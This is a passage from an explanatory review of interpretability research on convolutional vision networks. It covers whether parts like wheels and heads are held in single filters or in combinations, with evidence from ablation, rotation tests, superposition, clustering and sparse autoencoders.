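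These results are strong evidence that a network can classify images without highly class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. A network trained under a penalty may learn a different solution, just as the wider and batch-normalised networks described earlier reached similar accuracy with very different numbers of detectors.

Like the class-based tests described earlier, class selectivity can also misjudge a part detector. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network detects wheels, so it responds equally to cars and trucks and to no other class. Its selectivity is 0.8. A unit that detects heads, and responds equally to all six animal classes and to no others, scores only 0.29. Both are perfect part detectors, but the penalty would mainly affect the wheel unit. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features,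 and that their conclusions might not carry over to features.

### What removal can miss

If two filters both detect wheels, removing either one may have little effect even though the network uses both. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues chose their discriminative filters one at a time, so they could have overlooked a group of wheel filters that matter only together. The 14 or so part filters per class that failed the 2σ test may include some such filters.

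In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of redundancy. They removed 2,720 channels (filters) one at a time from networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. When a removal did noticeable damage, they replaced the missing activations with an estimate from eight other channels in the same layer. This helped in 84.3% of cases and undid a median of 68.7% of the damage.

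Much of the information in a channel is therefore also present in its neighbours, even when removing the channel hurts performance. The later layers had learned to take that information from one place and could not switch without retraining. So a large drop shows that the network uses a filter, but not that the filter is the only source of the information. Nor does a small drop show that the filter is unused, because the network may be using several copies of the information. Safaai and colleagues obtained their strongest results on small photographs, and redundancy could be higher or lower in networks trained on ImageNet.

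Removal can also give the later layers an input unlike any in training. A map full of zeros is normal for a filter that is usually inactive, but may never occur for one that is active in almost every photograph. When Morcos and colleagues fixed CIFAR-10 feature maps at their average values, accuracy fell further than when they set the maps to zero. A constant average may be less typical than zero for a filter that is inactive most of the time and strongly active occasionally.

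The problem is worse when researchers remove many filters at once. No photograph would leave 247 of AlexNet's 256 filters inactive at every position, so part of the 28.8-point drop could come from the unusual input to later layers rather than the loss of useful evidence. In that case, the nine remaining filters contribute even more than the table indicates. The same effect could also account for part of the drop to 2.1% accuracy in VGG-16 with only 20 units left.

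Even a clean removal tests the whole filter, not whether its label is right. If a filter responds to both wheels and the sides of cars, a lower score for cars doesn't show which response the network was using. *What is Missing?* (2026) reports that filters can also carry information about what is absent. Compared with pasting in a random image patch, pasting in one that strongly suppresses a channel significantly changed its activation for all 512 channels in the final layer of VGG-19 and for 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. Setting such a channel to zero could therefore have the same effect as both hiding the part that activates it and adding the content that suppresses it.

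### Recent tests of what networks use

A filter can respond strongly but have little effect on the output, so some researchers now choose filters by their estimated effect. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated how much each channel of a ResNet-50 added to or subtracted from the score of the network's top answer. A highly active channel can lower that score, which can't be determined from its activations alone.

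They then grouped channels that tended to contribute together and removed the leading channels of the group most closely associated with a class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this method needed to remove fewer channels to stop the network from recognising a class than the same procedure based on activations. It also worked better than the activation-based procedure in a vision transformer, but the removals were less effective there than in the convolutional network. Melander and colleagues tested classes rather than parts, but their results suggest that ranking part filters by AP could miss the ones the network relies on most.

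*LINE* (2026) describes the opposite intervention. It uses an image generator to erase the object named in a neuron's label while keeping the rest of the scene, and measures the change in the neuron's activation. This is better evidence of what the neuron responds to than its top-activating images alone, but it doesn't test whether the network uses that response.

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) projects each channel of a network back to the pixels and calculates how much of the result lies on the tail of one Birman cat. Removing the 70% of channels most concentrated on the tail left a class probability of 0.61, compared with 0.83 for a random 70% and 0.88 for the least concentrated 70%. The ranking came from a single photograph but also worked on others of the same class. But channels that concentrate on any small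 region of a cat might matter more than channels that spread over the whole picture. Repeating the ranking for an ear, a paw and a patch of background would show whether the effect is specific to the tail.

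## Are parts held in single filters or in combinations of filters?

Even AlexNet's better part detectors usually respond to other things as well. Researchers interpret this in different ways:

- Agrawal and colleagues describe AlexNet's middle layers as mostly a distributed code. One filter's activation is weak evidence for any class, and several filters have to be active together to tell classes apart. A few filters are exceptions that come close to being grandmother cells.
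- Bau and colleagues describe the layers as partly disentangled. In a fully disentangled layer, every unit would match one concept. They argue that training moves a network some of the way towards this, which makes single filters a meaningful place to look for concepts.
- *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction, or a particular weighted mixture of filters. A filter that contributes to several mixtures will look confused when someone examines it alone.

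Single filters may score low partly because the network represents concepts as directions, which are combinations of filters, while the tests measure one filter at a time. In that case, a well-chosen combination could detect wheels much better than any single filter in the layer. The low scores could also arise because the network only partly separates concepts into individual filters.

### How many filters does it take to recognise a cow?

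Agrawal and colleagues measured how widely AlexNet spreads the information about each of the 20 PASCAL object classes. For each class, they trained a linear classifier on the highest activation of each of the 256 layer-5 filters. They then ranked the filters by the size of their weights and retrained each classifier with only the top filter, the top two, and so on. The table gives the number of filters each classifier needed to reach 50% or 90% of the average precision (AP) it had with all 256.

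| Class | 50% of full AP | 90% of full AP | 90%, after fine-tuning for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 30 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 50 |

Before fine-tuning, the median number of filters needed to reach 90% of full AP is 40. Some classes could need fewer than the table suggests, because the researchers tested only certain group sizes (none between 50 and 80) and a better ranking of the filters might reach the same AP with fewer of them. The person class also has an advantage because it is the most common in PASCAL. Ranking the examples at random gives an AP equal to the class's share of them, so a single filter starts much closer to full AP for people than for cows.

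In a second experiment, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the strength of the activations matters by replacing every activation above zero with 1. This kept only the information about which filters were active and where. In layer 5, mean AP fell from 65.6 to 60.8 for classifying whole images and from 47.6 to 45.7 for detecting objects. On average, 28% of the layer's activations are above zero, or about 70 filters at each position. The pattern of active filters is therefore nearly as informative as the full activations, even though a weak activation of one filter is poor evidence on its own.

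These results are good evidence that AlexNet recognises objects from many filters at once. They are much weaker evidence about parts, because a network could have one perfect filter each for muzzles, horns, legs and tails and still need dozens of filters to recognise a cow reliably.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 most important filters for each class. They found little overlap between classes, though related classes shared more. Two random sets of 50 would share about 20% of their filters. Agrawal and colleagues took the low overlap as further evidence of a distributed code. But in a distributed code each filter also helps represent several concepts, so a separate set of filters for each class would fit specialisation at least as well.

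### One filter for a head and 49 for an aeroplane

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to select filters for individual parts in layer 5 of their fine-tuned AlexNet. It selected one filter for human heads, 16 for bicycle wheels and 49 for aeroplane bodies.

These results don't establish that the network represents heads in one filter and aeroplane bodies in 49, because the algorithm searched for the highest AP with no penalty for larger groups. In layer 2 it selected 30 filters for bicycle wheels and 45 for cow torsos, and neither group improved on the best single filter. A group smaller than the 49 filters selected for aeroplane bodies might do almost as well.

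Testing groups of filters also can't show whether parts are represented as directions, which are weighted combinations of filters. The algorithm pooled the boxes from all the filters in a group, so an extra filter could add detections but never cancel one. A weighted combination can also cancel detections, for example by giving a negative weight to a filter for headlights so that headlights aren't detected as small wheels. A direction could therefore detect a part well even if no group of filters does.

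Some filters detect the same part in different objects, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles. This fits the idea of a partly disentangled code, since such a filter seems to respond to the part regardless of the object it belongs to.

Only some part filters keep the same meaning from class to class, while filters for background and colour are more consistent. A grass filter, for example, usually responds to grass in photographs of most outdoor objects. The clearest example of a filter that responds to different parts in different classes is the one mentioned earlier, which responds to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. All three touch the ground at the bottom of an object, so the filter may be detecting a single pattern. It could also be a shared component of several unrelated directions, and its ten strongest images in each class aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

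### What happens when researchers rotate a layer?

Bau and colleagues tested whether single filters are easier to interpret than random mixtures of filters. Earlier work had found the two equally easy to interpret. If that were true, we would learn little from a single filter's label about how the network organises its information, because almost any mixture would have a label too.

Their test replaces the filters with mixtures of filters. Suppose a layer has only two filters, one for wheels (*w*) and one for grass (*g*). We can replace them with two new units:

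a = (w + g) / √2

b = (g − w) / √2

A wheel that gives *w* = 10 and *g* = 0 gives *a* = 7.1 and *b* = −7.1. A patch of grass with *w* = 0 and *g* = 10 gives 7.1 for both. Unit *a* doesn't distinguish wheels from grass, but no information is lost, because (a − b)/√2 returns the original value of *w*. The two new units are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. If f(x) is the layer's output for an image, Q is the rotation and g is the rest of the network, then

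g(Qᵀ(Q f(x))) = g(f(x))

so a network that first reverses the rotation gives exactly the same answers. Network Dissection, however, found 80% fewer unique detectors among the rotated units. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors, and the number fell as the rotation increased.

The experiment shows that the original filters match labelled concepts much better than random mixtures of them do. The rotated and original layers contain the same information, so a layer's usefulness for classification doesn't determine how many detectors it has.

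The loss of detectors under random rotation rules out the view that any direction is as good as any other, but it doesn't show that single filters are the best directions. In a random mixture of 256 filters, each filter has a typical weight of only 1/16, so the mixture hardly resembles any one of them. It would resemble a wheel direction made from three filters just as little. We would therefore expect a random rotation to remove most detectors whether the network represents parts in single filters or in small groups. The result is compatible with much of what the other interpretations claim.

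### Why would training favour single filters?

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace the special status of single filters to ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the filters are reordered before ReLU, or one is multiplied by a positive number, the next layer can undo the change. It generally can't undo a rotation, because ReLU treats each filter separately.

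In the two-filter example, suppose *w* is 3 and *g* is −3 before ReLU. ReLU keeps the 3, so the wheel can still be detected from the output. If the rotation is applied before ReLU, *a* is 0 and *b* is −4.2, so both outputs are zero and the wheel can no longer be detected.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, rotation made the units less interpretable, as it had in AlexNet. A ResNet-50 is built from residual blocks, groups of layers whose result the network adds to the block's input, and a ReLU normally follows each block. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 without these ReLUs, and rotating the blocks' output no longer reduced the number of interpretable units. In ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU at that point, rotation increased the number.

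The two networks without this ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units to begin with. The design of some layers therefore seems to make single filters special. AlexNet applies ReLU after every convolution, so examining its filters one at a time makes sense, but the same approach could miss much of what ConvNeXt has learned.

In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues trained pairs of small convolutional networks from different random weights, then connected the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through an adapter. When the adapter could mix filters freely, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals, which averaged 91.3%. When it could only reorder and rescale filters, the loss in accuracy was under about 10 percentage points at all but one layer. Many filters in one network evidently have a rough counterpart in the other, but the remaining loss suggests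 that some information is held in combinations of filters that differ from one network to the next.

### How can one filter serve several parts?

A layer with 256 filters can have at most 256 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. If most concepts are absent from most images, a network can represent concepts with overlapping directions and rarely confuse one with another. Researchers call this superposition. The next table shows an invented example in which two filters represent three parts.

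| Part in the image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 1 − filter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Window | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Leg | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Filter 1 responds to both wheels and legs, so it would be a weak wheel detector on its own. Subtracting filter 2 gives a value above zero only for wheels. However, a wheel and a window at the same position would cancel out, so superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

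In this example, a wheel raises the activation of filter 1 alone, but detecting the wheel requires both filters. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* therefore gives each concept two directions. The encoding direction is the change that the concept makes to the activations, and the decoding direction is the mixture of filters that best detects the concept while ignoring everything else. An experimenter should use the decoding direction to locate wheels, and change the activations along the encoding direction to test how wheels affect the network's answer.

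The main evidence that networks represent concepts as directions is that linear classifiers trained on their later layers recognise many kinds of concept well. The wider AlexNet described earlier also fits this view. Its extra filters produced many more detectors with almost no change in accuracy, as we would expect if filters had previously been sharing concepts. But a linear classifier learns from labelled examples, so its success shows only that a direction separates, for example, wheels from other things. The network may not use that direction.

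### Building wheel detectors from whole patterns of activation

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared single filters, unlabelled mixtures and labelled mixtures in one network. They proposed that networks represent parts by the joint activity of many filters, and looked for patterns of this joint activity in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

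They recorded the activations of all the filters in a layer at each image position as one list of numbers, and scaled every list to the same magnitude. They then used k-means clustering to group lists with similar patterns, and called each group a visual concept. They did this separately for six kinds of vehicle and merged similar groups, which left between 176 and 257 visual concepts for each kind. A visual concept detects a part when the activations at a position are close enough to the group's average pattern.

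To compare the visual concepts with single filters, the researchers used photographs with marked keypoints, such as the centre of a wheel. A detection counted as correct if it fell within 56 pixels of the keypoint, which is fairly generous for images 224 pixels on the shorter side. They also used the keypoint labels to train a linear classifier on the same kind of activations, as an approximate upper limit on performance. The table gives the AP for four of the seven keypoints on cars and the mean over all seven.

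| Keypoint on a car | Best single filter | Best visual concept | Classifier trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 86 | 92 | 97 |
| Headlight | 38 | 41 | 76 |
| Rear light | 19 | 36 | 45 |
| Rear window | 30 | 27 | 37 |
| Mean of seven keypoints | 38 | 45 | 58 |

One filter is already an excellent wheel detector under this test, and a mixture adds little. For headlights, the labelled classifier reaches an AP of 76, twice that of the best filter, so the network has a good deal of information about headlights without a filter dedicated to them. Counting single-filter detectors would miss this information. Even the labelled classifier does poorly on rear windows, which suggests that the network doesn't distinguish them well in this layer, at least in a form that a linear mixture can use.

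Wang and colleagues also marked parts more densely in about 10,000 photographs, with 35 parts for cars alone. For all six vehicles, the best visual concept had a higher average AP than the best filter, by 8 to 17 points. The average was 53 rather than 36 for cars and 39 rather than 23 for trains, but the gain was smaller for bicycles, from 75 to 83, because their parts already had good filters. For some aeroplane parts, the best filter had the higher AP.

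With 64 visual concepts, the mean AP for car keypoints was 40, compared with 38 for the best filters in a layer of 512, so having more candidates to choose from can't be the whole reason for the gain. The gain does depend on comparing patterns rather than strengths. When the researchers didn't scale the lists to the same length, mean AP fell from 48 to 35, below that of the single filters. The visual concepts also had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers built the ones for cars from photographs of cars, whereas the filters had to work for all of ImageNet.

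Visual concepts aren't exclusive to single parts either. Most respond to one, two or three parts that look alike, such as the side and front windows of a car. Others respond to background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks beneath trains. A part also usually has several visual concepts, which tend to cover different pieces of it. So although using whole patterns of activation gives better detectors, it doesn't give one detector per part.

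### Choosing one filter for each part of a bird

A filter that also responds to other things may still locate a part well enough for some purposes. Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used single filters to locate the parts of birds. They took the filters from a network trained on ImageNet and chose them using a separate set of bird photographs with marked part positions.

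For each filter, they computed how much a small change to each pixel would change the filter's total activation. They located the largest cluster of influential pixels and took its centre as the filter's position in that photograph. For each part, they then chose the filter *k* that minimised

Σᵢ ‖μᵢᵏ − zᵢ‖²

Here μᵢᵏ is the filter's position in photograph *i* and zᵢ is the marked position of the part. If no pixel in a new photograph influences the chosen filter, the method treats the part as hidden.

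Simon and colleagues conclude that a network trained on ImageNet already contains implicit part detectors, though they don't expect a one-to-one match between filters and parts. The selection rule could not establish such a match, because it selects the filter that points closest to a part, even if none points close to it. A filter that always pointed to the middle of a bird might be selected for the belly without responding to bellies in particular. The rule also considers only one position per photograph, so weaker responses elsewhere don't count against a filter.

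Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, removed the need for part labels by looking for filters whose positions kept a consistent arrangement from one photograph to the next, with separate arrangements for different views. This requirement excludes many background filters, since a leaf can be anywhere relative to a bird. The method improved on earlier ones for recognising bird species without part or box annotations. But a filter could meet the requirement without detecting a nameable part, for example by always responding to the place where the wing meets the tail.

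### Do learned directions detect more parts?

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* treats the activations at each image position as a point in a space with one dimension per filter. It then learns a set of directions in that space, each with a threshold, without using concept labels. The training objective favours solutions in which most positions exceed only a few thresholds, and it penalises detectors that are almost never or almost always active.

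The method also shifts the activations to a point where every detector's output is uncertain, and favours directions for which the network's prediction is then uncertain too. Network Dissection assigns labels only after the directions are learned, still with an overlap threshold of 0.04.

The table compares the 512 filters with 512 learned directions in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes.

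| | Single filters | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Units or directions with a label | 414 | 407 |
| Different concepts | 204 | 269 |
| Units or directions labelled as parts | 11 | 11 |
| Different parts | 8 | 11 |
| Mean precision | 69% | 81% |
| Mean recall | 20% | 20% |
| Mean AP | 43 | 47 |

There are slightly fewer directions than labeled filters, but the directions cover more concepts because fewer of them duplicate one another. They are also more exclusive on average. They find the same share of their concepts as the filters do, with fewer false detections. A variant of the method has a higher mean AP (51) and finds 10 different parts.

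The results for parts are weaker. The learned directions match three more of the dataset's 234 part labels than the filters do, and the number of part detectors doesn't change. The averages are also poor evidence of whether the part detectors became more exclusive, because only 11 of the 407 labelled directions match parts, while 236 match scenes. An improvement confined to scenes and objects could produce the same averages.

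The gain in precision varies between networks. Three others had large gains, from 47% to 72% in a ResNet50 trained on video clips of actions, from 56% to 73% in EfficientNet and from 58% to 75% in Inception-v3. In VGG16, an older network closer in design to AlexNet, precision rose only from 58% to 62% and AP from 29 to 30. Either VGG16's filters are already close to the best directions, or this method doesn't find better directions.

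A cleaner direction doesn't necessarily affect the network's predictions more. On a scale where 1 is the strongest and most consistent effect, ResNet18's predictions had an average sensitivity of 0.63 to changes along the learned directions and 0.69 to changes in single filters. For VGG16, the averages were 0.90 for the directions and 0.87 for the filters.

### Sparse autoencoders and the number of features

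Many recent studies look for directions with sparse autoencoders, the method mentioned earlier. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical design. Each image patch has 768 activations, written as x, which the autoencoder converts into 8,192 features, z, and then back into an estimate of the original:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise

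error in x̂ + λ × mean of |z|

The error term preserves information, and the second term keeps most features at or near zero for any one patch. The study sets λ to 0.01. This objective doesn't refer to parts, so a feature could be active on very few patches and still respond to both wheels and clocks.

According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), single units in convolutional networks and transformers are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts, while the features of a sparse autoencoder often correspond to parts, textures or elements of a scene. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such features as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments on the network. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to an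 older convolutional network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), and reports examples of superposition that extend across layers.

The evidence that features match parts often comes from the images that activate them most, as it did for filters a decade earlier. For example, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature whose top images show several species of gull, all grey above and white below. The feature could detect a bird's upper and lower parts, gulls, or a grey and white pattern. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* states that top images are useful only when a feature responds to a particular place in the image, and can mislead when it depends on information from a wider area.

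Testing against known answers is harder. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses collages of objects to check whether each kind of object has a feature that activates when it is present. Another dataset contains bird images in which researchers replaced one attribute with another, but it was designed for a different kind of model. The paper identifies a remaining gap in tests with known answers on complex images. The collage benchmark also provides little evidence about parts, since it tests whole objects placed side by side.

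Until such tests exist for parts, the larger number of features is a reason for caution. If one in 1,000 matched some part label by chance, we would expect fewer than one such match among 768 units but about eight among 8,192 features. A fair comparison would choose the best feature for each part on one set of photographs, score it on another, and do the same with an equal number of random directions.

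More features could also make each detector more precise but cause it to miss more examples of its part. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* is named for this problem, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several features. If five features each found a different fifth of all wheels and never responded to anything else, each would have perfect precision but an AP of only 20. All five would fail the threshold of 30 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used, although together they would detect every wheel without a mistake.
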